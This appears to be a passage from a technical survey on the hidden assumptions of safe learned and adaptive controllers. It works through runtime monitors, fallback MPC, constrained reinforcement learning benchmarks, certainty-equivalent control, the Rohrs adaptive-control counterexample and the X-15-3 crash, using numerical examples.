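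The alarm came after one step in both cases, but in the second case the plant was too close to its limit. As the reachability calculation showed, the controller can hold only |x| ≤ 0.8 against a disturbance of 0.6. Under u = −x, the first step of the disturbance moves the state from x to 0.5x + 0.6, which is at most 0.8 only if x ≤ 0.4. The plant therefore has to stay within |x| ≤ 0.4 in normal operation. A disturbance of up to 0.2 can push the state as far as 0.4, so the alarm threshold has to be 0.2 instead of 0.5.

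The same reasoning gives a formula. Let W be the largest disturbance that the fallback must withstand, and let a be the alarm threshold. Before the alarm the state stays within 2a. The first larger disturbance takes it to at most a + W, and the fallback can hold 2(1 − W). So

a + W ≤ 2(1 − W), which gives a ≤ 2 − 3W.

| Largest disturbance W | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safe alarm threshold | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
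| Range in normal operation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Range the fallback can hold | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If W is larger than 2/3, no controller can hold any range within the limits.

A slow response needs even more margin. If the fallback starts one step late, a plant at 0 goes to 0.6 and then to 0.9. Even the strongest command then takes it to 0.95, so the plant cannot be recovered, although this case was harmless without the delay.

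A lower threshold also means more false alarms, since a gust of 0.3 now triggers the fallback. The formula still needs W, the bound on the worst disturbance that the fallback will face, and no monitor can confirm it. This bound replaces the one on normal disturbances. On plant B, an engineer who trusts a value of W up to 2/3 might as well run the stronger controller all the time. A monitor is more useful when the fallback interrupts the system's task, as landing does for a delivery drone.

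### Keeping a fallback within reach

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) plan ahead for the failure of a neural network that estimates a drone's position from camera images. The network may fail on unfamiliar images, and the drone must then rely on its remaining sensors.

At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that start with the same command. The fallback plan does not use the camera and must end in a recovery set, where the drone can stay safe without it. If the alarm comes after the shared command, the controller can still follow the rest of the fallback plan.

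In one simulation, the drone has to cross a road and may land on either side but not on the road. The controller keeps a landing on the near side possible and slows down until it finds a safe plan for the far side, and only then crosses. A controller that began to plan its fallback only after the camera failed had to crash-land on the road.

The monitor uses a score for how unusual the images look, with a threshold set by conformal prediction from runs in which the network failed. The probability that it misses a failure is at most

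δ + 1/(n + 1) + D.

The engineer chooses δ, n is the number of recorded failures, and D measures how much the distribution of failures in operation differs from that of the recorded ones. With δ = 5% and 99 recorded failures, the bound is 6% plus D. Sinha and colleagues write that one cannot bound D tightly without further assumptions. D is zero if the environments come from the same distribution as before and the engineer collected the data with the same controller and a perfect monitor. A perfect monitor is possible in a simulator, where the true position is known, and all their tests were simulations.

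The method also assumes a bound on the wind, and that the remaining sensors always work.

### Learning outside the verified model

An alarm shows that the model is wrong but doesn't identify the right one. In the earlier method that Platzer presents, the learning algorithm may then try actions outside the verified set. The rationale is that the proof relied on the model that has just failed, so staying within the verified set could also cause a crash. During this phase, which has no safety guarantee, the learner uses a numerical version of the monitor as a reward signal.

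Fulton and Platzer restore a guarantee by starting with several models. The controller may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model. After each step, it removes the models inconsistent with the measured motion, which usually allows more actions. For example, suppose plant B's coefficient could be 1.5 or 1.7, with disturbances up to 0.3. At x = 0.5 and u = −0.5, the first model predicts a next state between −0.05 and 0.55, and the second predicts one between 0.05 and 0.65. A measurement of 0.6 would rule out 1.5, but 0.3 would rule out neither.

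In simulations of adaptive cruise control, an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration. The new method caused no crashes during 1,000 training episodes, while the earlier method caused 204.

The theorem requires that one model in the starting set is accurate. If none is, the measurements may eventually rule them all out. The published algorithm would then treat every action as safe, because no model would be left to check it against. An implementation needs a separate rule for this case.

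A controller may be unable to identify the right model safely, even when that model is in its set. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies controllers that must be safe under every model they have not ruled out. Such a controller needs the evidence to rule out a model before it takes any action that would be unsafe under that model.

His example is a device that may be healthy or worn. Each command u earns a reward of u and uses up θu² of a thermal margin, where θ is zero for a healthy device and positive for a worn one. The only clue to the device's condition is a noisy signal with mean θu. Take θ = 1 for the worn device, a margin of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and commands between 0 and 1.

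The controller is safe on a worn device only if it keeps the sum of all squared commands, u², within 1. Before the sum reaches that limit, the signal provides at most 0.5 nats (a logarithmic unit) of evidence about wear. With 1,000 steps and a permitted risk of one in a million, ruling out wear takes roughly ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats. Smaller commands do not help, because the evidence they provide shrinks in proportion to the margin they use.

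A controller that knew the device was healthy would earn 1,000, and one that always treats it as worn would earn about 32. Saligrama's bound implies that any controller safe for both devices must lose at least about 290 of the 1,000 when the device is healthy. This loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

A controller can do better when a safe action that it can repeat is also informative. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is safe and also reveals how good the brakes are. The total loss then grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of steps.

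### Which assumptions a monitor can check

| Assumption | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|
| The proof allows this command | Check it before the actuator acts |
| The last disturbance was within its bound | Check it after the plant has moved |
| The actuator delivered the command | Detect a large error, but not always tell it from a disturbance |
| A backup plan exists from this state | Find one, valid only if the model is right |
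| The sensor is as accurate as stated | Detect some errors, more reliably with a second sensor |
| One of the candidate models is right | Show that all of them are wrong, never that one is right |
| The fallback will work when needed | Check parts of it in advance, such as whether the brakes respond |
| No future disturbance will exceed W | Nothing until one does |

Sensor errors are especially hard to detect because the controller and the monitor often use the same sensor. For example, if plant B's sensor always reads 0.1 too high, the controller applies the negative of the reading, and the disturbance is a constant −0.44, the true state settles at −1.08, outside the limit. The sensor reads −0.98, which is within the limit, and the monitor calculates a disturbance of −0.49, which is within the bound of 0.5, so it raises no alarm. An accurate second sensor would reveal the problem, because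 the two readings would differ by 0.1.

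## Controllers without proofs and what they have achieved

Many learned controllers run without a verified filter or a proof. Their designers use methods that have worked in trials, such as training in a randomised simulator, penalising constraint violations instead of forbidding them, or treating an estimated model as exact. Each method has its own assumptions, which usually go unstated.

### Training in a randomised simulator

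Reinforcement learning needs more trials than most machines could withstand, so engineers usually run it in a simulator. The policy is a neural network. The computer simulates a batch of runs with some randomness in the commands and adds up the reward of each run. It then changes the network's weights to make the commands that led to higher rewards more likely, and repeats. The update uses only recorded states, commands and rewards, so it also works with effects that are hard to handle in a proof, such as collisions.

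A policy trained on a single simulated plant may rely on details that the real plant does not share. Domain randomisation counters this by drawing new physical parameters, such as drag or motor strength, for each simulated run. The policy then has to do well on average over the range of parameters.

Suppose the simulator draws plant B's coefficient evenly between 1.3 and 1.7, the controller is u = −gx without an actuator limit, and the reward is the negative of the sum of x². The best gain is then 1.5. It stabilises every plant with a coefficient between 0.5 and 2.5, a much wider range than the one used in training. But if the real command arrives one step late, the loop becomes

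xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ − 1.5xₖ₋₁,

which is unstable for every coefficient a. Randomising a over a wider range would not have helped, because the simulator left out the delay.

The method therefore assumes that the simulator includes every effect that matters and that the policy works for the real plant's parameter values, usually because the range covers them. It also assumes that good average performance is enough. A combination of parameters that makes one run in a thousand fail hardly changes the average, so it has little influence on the policy.

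### Drone racing

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe Swift, a quadcopter that races using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. They first trained a policy in simulation, then flew it on the real track while a motion-capture system measured the drone's true position. From these flights they learned how the real drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They added these differences to the simulator and continued training. This method uses measured errors instead of a guessed range, but it assumes that the errors in a race resemble the recorded ones.

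Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

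Swift won 15 of 25 races, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 79% for its probability of winning. The races show that Swift can compete with champions, but not that it is better. Losing eight of 25 races through collisions may be acceptable in a sport, but a similar failure rate would not be acceptable for a delivery drone. The policy had no information about its opponent and no training in recovering from a crash. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the system can fail if the track looks different from its training data, for instance because the lighting has changed.

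*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with two optimal-control methods. The first, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest trajectory before the flight, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it. The second, contouring control, plans during the flight, balancing progress along a path against distance from it. All three methods were designed with the same simple drone model. In simulation, each method flew the drone from 50 random starting positions with a delay of 40 milliseconds. The table gives the share of successful flights.

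| | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the simple model | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| Simulation with realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |
| Average lap time, real drone | none completed | 5.54 s | 5.35 s |

These figures are for controllers set to fly as fast as possible. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit completed every real flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. The learned policy was about 13% faster but failed in 15% of its flights, so an engineer who must avoid crashes would choose the slower controller.

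The comparison also did not test a controller with a stability proof against one without. Song and colleagues note that the racing problem is nonconvex, which causes difficulties for MPC stability theory. The optimal controllers used an explicit model, but nothing in the comparison suggests that a stability theorem covered them on the real drone.

In a further experiment that helps explain the result, reinforcement learning had to follow the same precomputed trajectory as MPC. It did so less accurately than MPC, and both failed in the realistic simulation. When it was rewarded for progress towards the next gate instead, it passed every gate in that simulation, even without domain randomisation. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for corrections, much like plant B at x = 1. The policy rewarded for progress kept further from the edges of the gates.

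On a more powerful drone, the learned policy reached 108 km/h and completed all 15 laps, in five flights of three laps each. One flight used an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply. By the earlier calculation for clean test runs, 15 successes support the conclusion that the failure risk is below about 18% per lap, but only if the laps are independent. The policy also beat the lap times of the same three champions, but it relied on a motion-capture system that gave it almost perfect knowledge of its position.

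### Penalties instead of hard limits

The racing reward shows how a penalty replaces a limit. At each step the policy earns the distance it has gained towards the next gate, minus a small charge for fast rotation. A collision costs 10 and finishing earns 10. Ignoring discounting and lost progress, an extra 1% risk of a crash costs the policy

0.01 · (10 + 10) = 0.2

on average. If a riskier line raises the rest of the reward by more than 0.2, the policy should take it. Whoever chooses the penalty therefore also chooses how much risk is acceptable, perhaps without realising it. Brunke and colleagues class limits on expected cost with such penalties, as the weakest kind of constraint.

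Choosing a fixed penalty is difficult. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard earns 3 extra points of reward and adds 1 to the safety cost. With a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, the best policy always takes the shortcut, and with a penalty of 4 it never does. If the average cost must not exceed 0.5, the best policy takes the shortcut half the time, but no fixed penalty makes that policy the only optimal one.

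*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similarly abrupt change for a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a safe area. The robot incurred a huge safety cost with a penalty of 1, and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. After each batch of runs, the algorithm updates the penalty λ by

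λ ← max(0, λ + α · (measured cost − d)),

where d is the permitted average cost and α sets the speed of adjustment. With d = 25, α = 0.05 and a measured cost of 45, λ rises by 1. It falls again when the cost drops below 25. Another method, which *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) describes, raises the reward while the policy respects the limit and otherwise works only on lowering the cost.

All these methods assume that violations during training are acceptable, which is usually true in a simulator. They also assume that the training runs contain the dangerous events.

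### Constrained policy optimisation and simpler penalties

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, at least approximately. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), calculates the penalty from scratch at every update. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is at most d and whose commands differ from the old policy's by at most δ on average. The difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

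The prediction uses states that the old policy visited, but the new policy will visit others. The theorem bounds the resulting error. If the old policy is one of the candidates and the algorithm solves the update exactly, then

new cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. ε is the largest change, over all states, in expected future cost from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step.

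This bound can be very weak. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 1,400ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the total discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules out nothing once ε is above about 0.07. Because ε is the worst case over all states, a single state can push it above that value.

The code also differs from the theorem. A version of the update with a stronger guarantee takes steps too small to be useful, so CPO limits the change in the policy instead. It replaces the cost with a linear approximation, estimates it from sampled runs, and solves the resulting problem approximately. It also checks the constraint before accepting an update, but with data from the old policy. To leave a margin, most of the 2017 experiments added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

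In those experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of task and simulated robot. A method with an adaptive penalty often exceeded the limit or overcorrected.

Experiments in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) reversed this result. Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, with a new layout in every episode. The robots are a point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO on 18 of these tasks, with three training runs per task. They also tested adaptive penalties combined with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

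The table gives reward and excess cost relative to PPO without any limit. An excess of 0 means that the policy respected the limit.

| | Reward, all tasks | Excess cost, all tasks | Reward, Doggo | Excess cost, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| PPO with adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO with adaptive penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

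If PPO without a limit has a cost of 75, CPO's score of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 55, more than twice the permitted 25. The penalty methods came close to respecting the limit but gave up most of the reward. On the Doggo tasks they earned almost none, and a robot that achieves nothing can easily keep its safety cost low. PPO without a limit learned to walk on these tasks, so the difficulty was learning to walk safely.

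Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors, and infer that the new tasks are harder than those of 2017. The penalty methods also used approximations, but the same error could affect them differently. Suppose every update leads to a cost 5 higher than predicted. A CPO update that targets 25 then gives 30. The next update starts from the measured 30, targets 25 again and gives 30 again. An adaptive penalty keeps rising while the cost is above 25, so the cost cannot settle at 30. Control engineers call this integral action, and thermostats and autopilots use it to remove constant errors. The example shows that such an offset is possible, not that it caused the benchmark result.

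There are other possible causes. The 2019 tests left out the learned safety margin that CPO had used in 2017. Ray and colleagues also tuned each class of algorithm by hand, and they warn that better tuning might change a class's results.

The choice of code matters as well. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, compared different implementations of the same algorithms by their ratio of average reward to average cost:

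| Implementation | CPO | TRPO with adaptive penalty | PPO with adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own code | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Safety Starter Agents | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.17 | 0.46 | not listed |

CPO did clearly worse than the penalty methods with Safety Starter Agents, the code that OpenAI released with Safety Gym, but about as well as them with the newer code. These figures do not overturn the 2019 result, because the ratio does not show whether a policy respected the limit. They suggest, however, that part of that result may have come from the implementation.

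Researchers still use both kinds of method as baselines, for example in *CSPO* (2026). *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) introduces a newer method and reports violations in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on a car task and a Doggo task, with rewards close to the best baseline's. On a racing-car task, the method had fewer violations than two competing methods but earned less reward. These results come from the developers' own simulations, with five training runs per task, but they suggest that constrained learning can now achieve safe walking.

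These benchmarks all provide little evidence about rare events. Ray and colleagues trained the point and car robots for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A hazard that occurs in one episode in 10,000 would appear about once during training. Even if it caused the maximum cost of 1,000, it would add only 0.1 to the average cost per episode, so neither the penalty nor the final score would change noticeably. Ray and colleagues also point out that standard model-free methods without a memory of past experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

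### Treating the estimated model as exact

Certainty-equivalent control, also called nominal control, is the simplest way to use a learned model. The engineer fits a model to data, computes the best controller for that model, and runs it on the plant without allowing for error. The table shows how much the average cost rises on plant B if the engineer underestimates the coefficient of 1.5, when the effect of the command is known, the actuator has no limit, disturbances are random, and the cost per step is x² + u².

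| Estimated coefficient | 1.45 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 0.5% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 56% | 563% | unstable |

When the error is small, the extra cost grows roughly with the square of the error, so small errors add very little cost. Large errors can destabilise the plant.

*Coarse-ID Control* had left open why this method seems to work so well in industry. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, then proved that

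extra cost ≤ C · ε²,

where ε is a bound on the error in the estimated coefficients and C depends on the plant and the cost. The earlier robust design had a bound proportional to ε. Since ε shrinks like 1/√N with N measurements, a hundred times more data divides the new bound by 100 and the old one by only 10.

The theorem for a controller that measures the full state has these conditions:

- The plant is linear, with independent Gaussian disturbances.
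- The cost is quadratic and penalises every state variable and every command.
- Suitable commands can take the plant from any state to any other. Another version of the proof requires only that some linear feedback stabilises the plant.
- ε is small enough.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because the permitted size of ε depends on the true plant. It can also be far stricter than necessary. For plant B with the cost above, the general theorem allows an error of less than 0.0002. But the loop stays stable until the estimate is about 0.65 below the true value of 1.5, an error more than 3,000 times as large. Mania and colleagues chose simple formulas over tight ones, so the gap comes more from the proof than from the controller.

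The server farm from *Coarse-ID Control* is linear and satisfies the theorem's other conditions, but naive control sometimes let the servers overheat because the estimates were too poor for the theorem to apply. To save electricity, the cost function weights commands 1,000 times as heavily as temperatures, which alone reduces the ε permitted by the bound by a factor of 1,000.

Mania and colleagues write that certainty equivalence needs a much smaller ε than the robust design to guarantee a stable loop. The robust design is therefore better when data are scarce, while certainty equivalence usually achieves a lower control cost when they are plentiful. The theorem also does not account for limits on states and commands. With plant B's actuator limit of ±1, Gaussian disturbances will eventually push the state past 2, where the actuator alone cannot bring it back. The proof explains part of the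 method's success, but it does not cover industrial loops with limited valve openings.

The controller was the same before and after 2019, so its earlier lack of a proof was little indication of how well it worked. CPO had a theorem from the start and still exceeded its limits more than methods without one. These cases do not support ranking methods with proofs above heuristics in general, and the ranking among heuristics also varies from case to case. In the server-farm simulations of *Coarse-ID Control*, model-free reinforcement learning did not find a decent controller even with ten times as much data as the model-based methods. The racing policy came from the same broad family and beat optimal control, but it could practise in a simulator for as long as it needed, which an engineer who has to learn from experiments on the real plant cannot do.

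## How adaptive control's stability proofs failed in practice

Most of the learned controllers described so far stop learning before they go into service. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its gains while it runs, to handle a plant with unknown coefficients. Around 1980, several groups proved that such control loops are stable. Within a few years, simulations showed the same algorithms becoming unstable on plants that differed only slightly from those in the proofs.

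### How the gains adapt

In model-reference adaptive control, the engineer chooses a reference model, which describes how the plant ought to respond to a command signal r. The controller then adjusts its gains until the plant responds in the same way. The best-known example comes from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Its plant, as the engineer imagines it, and its reference model are

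dy/dt = −y + 2u

dy_M/dt = −3y_M + 3r.

The engineer knows the form of the first equation but not the numbers in it. At every moment the controller does three things:

1. It measures y and computes the error e = y − y_M.
2. It applies the command u = k_r·r − k·y.
3. It adjusts the gains at the rates dk_r/dt = −e·r and dk/dt = e·y.

For instance, if y is positive and too high, k rises and the command falls. With k_r = 1.5 and k = 1, the plant would follow the reference model exactly.

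The proof uses a Lyapunov function that contains the error and the distance of the gains from these ideal values:

V = e²/2 + (k_r − 1.5)² + (k − 1)²

Differentiating V and inserting the three rules gives dV/dt = −3e². V never rises, so the gains stay bounded, and for any bounded r the error goes to zero. The controller does not need either of the plant's two numbers to achieve this. But because the decrease in V depends only on e, the rules do not move the gains towards 1.5 and 1 once the error is zero.

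### What the proofs assumed

For general linear plants, the assumptions refer to the transfer function, a ratio of two polynomials in a variable s. For the plant above it is 2/(s + 1). The roots of the denominator are the plant's poles, and the roots of the numerator are its zeros. The standard proofs assumed that

- the engineer knows the relative degree, the number of poles minus the number of zeros;
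- the engineer knows an upper limit on the number of poles, which is the plant's order;
- all zeros are stable, because the controller in effect cancels them, and cancelling an unstable one leaves a hidden signal that grows;
- the engineer knows the sign of the plant's gain, since with the wrong sign every adjustment goes in the wrong direction.

The fourth assumption proved partly unnecessary. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, Nussbaum disproved in 1983 a conjecture that no controller could stabilise a plant if the sign was unknown.

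The relative degree matters because it affects how far the plant's output lags behind its input. If the input to a stable linear plant is a sine wave, the output settles to a sine wave of the same frequency, usually with a delay. Engineers express this lag as an angle, and at 180° the output moves exactly opposite to the input. For 2/(s + 1), the lag never exceeds 90°. The proofs require the controlled plant to stay within the same limit, and knowing the relative degree lets the designer achieve this.

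No physical plant satisfies the order assumption exactly. A motor's current takes time to build up, a shaft twists, and a sensor responds with a lag. Each of these effects adds poles, and a model that includes them all still omits faster ones. No finite number of poles can exactly represent a pure time delay. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), the conference version of the paper, concludes that real plants have no upper bound on the number of poles and zeros. The order assumption is therefore always false, whereas many assumptions in earlier sections might be true even though they could not be confirmed. The theorem's practical value depended entirely on what happens when a plant violates the assumption slightly.

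### The counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues added a fast part to the plant:

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor has two poles that respond about 15 times as fast as the original pole. Its gain is 1 for constant inputs, so a slow experiment would not reveal it. It raises the plant's relative degree from one to three.

The effect on a loop with fixed gains is easy to calculate. Without the fast part, the loop is stable for every k above −0.5, and more feedback is always safe. With it, the loop is stable only if

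31 · 259 > 229 + 458k, so k < 17.03.

At this limit the loop oscillates at about 16.1 radians per second, or 2.6 cycles per second. The simulations start from k = 0.65 and k_r = 1.14, far from the limit. The disturbances are added to the measured output.

| Command signal r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
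| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | gains drift until unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | gains drift until unstable |

The drift is simplest to follow in the last row. The command is zero, so the reference model's output is zero, and the error equals the measured output z. The rule for k becomes

dk/dt = z²,

which is never negative. Feedback reduces the effect of the disturbance to about z = 3/(1 + 2k) but never to zero, so k keeps rising. Solving this equation gives roughly 24 seconds for k to reach 5, 170 seconds to reach 10 and 800 seconds to reach 17. Over that time the error shrinks from 1.30 to 0.09, and anyone watching the output would conclude that the controller was getting better. Beyond 17 an oscillation builds up. It makes z² larger, which raises k faster still.

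A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. As Rohrs and colleagues note, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. With a disturbance of 0.3, the 800 seconds become about 22 hours, so an afternoon of testing would not reveal the problem. Earlier, plant A overshot its limit in proportion to the error in the assumption, and plant B diverged once the disturbance passed a threshold. Here a disturbance of any size causes instability if it lasts long enough.

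A sinusoidal disturbance causes the drift in a similar way. It appears in both the error and the measured output, which the rule for k multiplies together. The product therefore contains a squared sine wave, whose average is positive. The constant command of 2 does little to prevent the drift, because the plant's steady output matches the model's whenever k_r = k + 0.5. The (k_r, k) pairs (1.5, 1) and (10.5, 10) both satisfy this condition, so the gains can move along this line without changing the steady output.

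The runs at 16.1 radians per second fail for a different reason. At that frequency the controlled plant lags by 180°, so each correction reinforces the error it was meant to reduce. The adaptation strengthens the corrections over time, and the oscillation grows. In the first run, the loop became unstable while the gains were still well within the range that linear analysis predicts to be stable. In the second run, at 8 radians per second, the lag is only 133°, and the loop did not become unstable.

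Rohrs and colleagues also tried a plant whose fast part was slower and less damped. A disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t was enough to destabilise it, because the gains did not have to drift as far. Other researchers had suggested low-pass filters, which remove fast signals, but these did not help. Filtering the error only moved the destabilising input to a lower frequency.

### Whether the example was fair

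The journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, a pioneer of adaptive control, directly after the paper. He accepted the simulations but disagreed with the explanation. Rohrs and colleagues had traced the trouble to operators of infinite gain, parts of the adaptation mechanism whose output can grow without limit relative to their input. Åström blamed the command signal. A constant command can determine only one gain, and this controller has two, so the gains end up somewhere on a line of possible values and drift along it. He argued that a sine wave can determine both gains, and that the fast dynamics cause no difficulty if the wave is slow enough and strong enough compared with the noise.

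That explains the rows with a constant command well, but it is a weaker defence of the algorithms as published, because a thermostat or a chemical plant's controller holds a constant value most of the time. Åström conceded that engineers may not be able to prescribe the command. He summed up his advice for that case as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data", and suggested that engineers can monitor how informative the command is and add test signals or switch adaptation off when it is uninformative.

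The first row of the table also limits the objection. Its command contains a constant and a sine wave, which is rich enough by the usual measure, yet it destabilised the loop by itself. Rohrs and colleagues therefore wrote that the richness must be concentrated at low frequencies, and that even then the loop may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

Both sides changed their positions during the argument. The 1983 version of the paper said that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods. Its acknowledgments credited two colleagues with finding errors in earlier simulations. The 1985 version allowed the algorithms' use where a known stable backup controller or another safety net is available. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify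 all adaptive control algorithms, and treats it as one of several failures that theorists have since explained.

Anderson's list also includes bursting, in which an adaptive loop runs quietly for a long time, breaks into violent oscillation and then recovers. One explanation is drift, in which the gains wander while the signals carry little information, until the loop becomes unstable. The oscillation then supplies the missing information, and the gains return to reasonable values. Anderson's review also covers the unpredictable failure of the MIT rule, an early method that adjusts the gains in whichever direction reduces the squared error. It also includes the principle that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. If an adaptive algorithm moves the gains outside that range, it relies on a model that no longer describes the loop. The conformal bounds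 that failed after a change of controller had the same weakness.

### The repairs and what they assume

A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists modifications that researchers developed to counteract these instabilities. The constant disturbance of 3, with the same slow-drift estimate as before, is a convenient test of the main ones.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, k stops rising at 2.5, where the error has fallen to 3/(1 + 5) = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, k would keep rising to 29.5, far beyond the limit of 17. The engineer therefore needs a bound on the disturbance and must accept a permanent error of up to the threshold.

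Leakage adds a term that constantly pulls the gains back towards zero or some other preset value:

dk/dt = z² − σk

With σ = 0.01, k settles at about 5.7 for the disturbance of 3, and at 1 for a disturbance of 0.3. With σ = 0.0001 and the larger disturbance, k would pass 17. To choose σ, the engineer needs some idea of the disturbance and of how much gain the fast dynamics tolerate. Even when nothing is wrong, leakage pulls the gains away from their correct values.

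Persistent excitation means varying the command enough to determine all the gains, which removes the line along which they drift. To achieve this, the engineer has to disturb the plant deliberately, at frequencies where the model is accurate, and strongly enough to outweigh other disturbances of unknown size.

Projection keeps the gains within a preset range, so if k may not exceed 10, it cannot reach 17. But the engineer has to know beforehand that 10 is safe and that a good gain lies below it. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states are all measured. According to an MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, the foundations of robust adaptive control date from the early 1980s, but practically meaningful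 stability margins had remained an open problem. The thesis reports a solution for the same kind of plant.

All these repairs replace exact knowledge of the plant's order with a rough limit on some quantity, which an engineer is more likely to be able to judge. Other difficulties remain. Anderson and Gevers point out in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control* that an adaptive loop may produce extremely large signals before it converges. A proof that all signals stay bounded doesn't guarantee that they stay small enough for the machine to survive. Anderson and Gevers also note that with an unknown plant, nobody can know whether the desired performance is achievable.

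### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15-3 rocket plane crashed on 15 November 1967, about a decade before the stability proofs for adaptive control. People often cite the crash as a consequence of trusting adaptive control, but it cannot be an example of engineers being misled by a theorem. Lecture slides from Lund University's *Adaptive Control* (2018) place it in a "brave era" in which engineers had an idea, built a system and flew it without analysis.

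Only the third of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes how it worked. High gains gave the best handling, so the MH-96 kept raising them. When a filter detected oscillations above a set level in the frequency range where instability was likely to appear, the controller lowered the gains again. Pilots generally rated the third aircraft as good as or better than the other two, especially during re-entry.

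On the fatal flight, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb. The aircraft's heading began to drift, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet it was pointing 15° to the right of its path. It kept drifting and entered a spin at about Mach 5. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at about 118,000 feet but was left in an upside-down dive at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

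The NASA and Air Force accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, and found that the electrical fault had added to the pilot's workload. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening for vertigo. These measures address the drift and the spin. The adaptive controller's documented contribution came later, when its oscillation ended a recovery already under way, though nobody can know whether Adams would otherwise have pulled out of the dive.

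Shorter accounts tend to omit this distinction. For example, a photo caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report as saying that the aircraft crashed "due to a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", but mentions neither the spin nor the electrical fault.

Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger role. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and an ordinary feedback loop in place of the pilot, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft's heading drifted by about 15°, and the aircraft departed from its path near the peak, spun and showed a limit cycle. It did not recover from the spin, and a planned rocking manoeuvre that was excessive in the real flight was normal in the simulation.

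The simulation shows that a failure of this size could produce much of what happened. It is weak evidence that one occurred, because Dydek and colleagues had no flight recording from the crash, and they write in their own list of events that the disturbance "slightly degrades control". The simulation also cannot test the board's explanation, because its feedback loop does not model misread instruments or vertigo.

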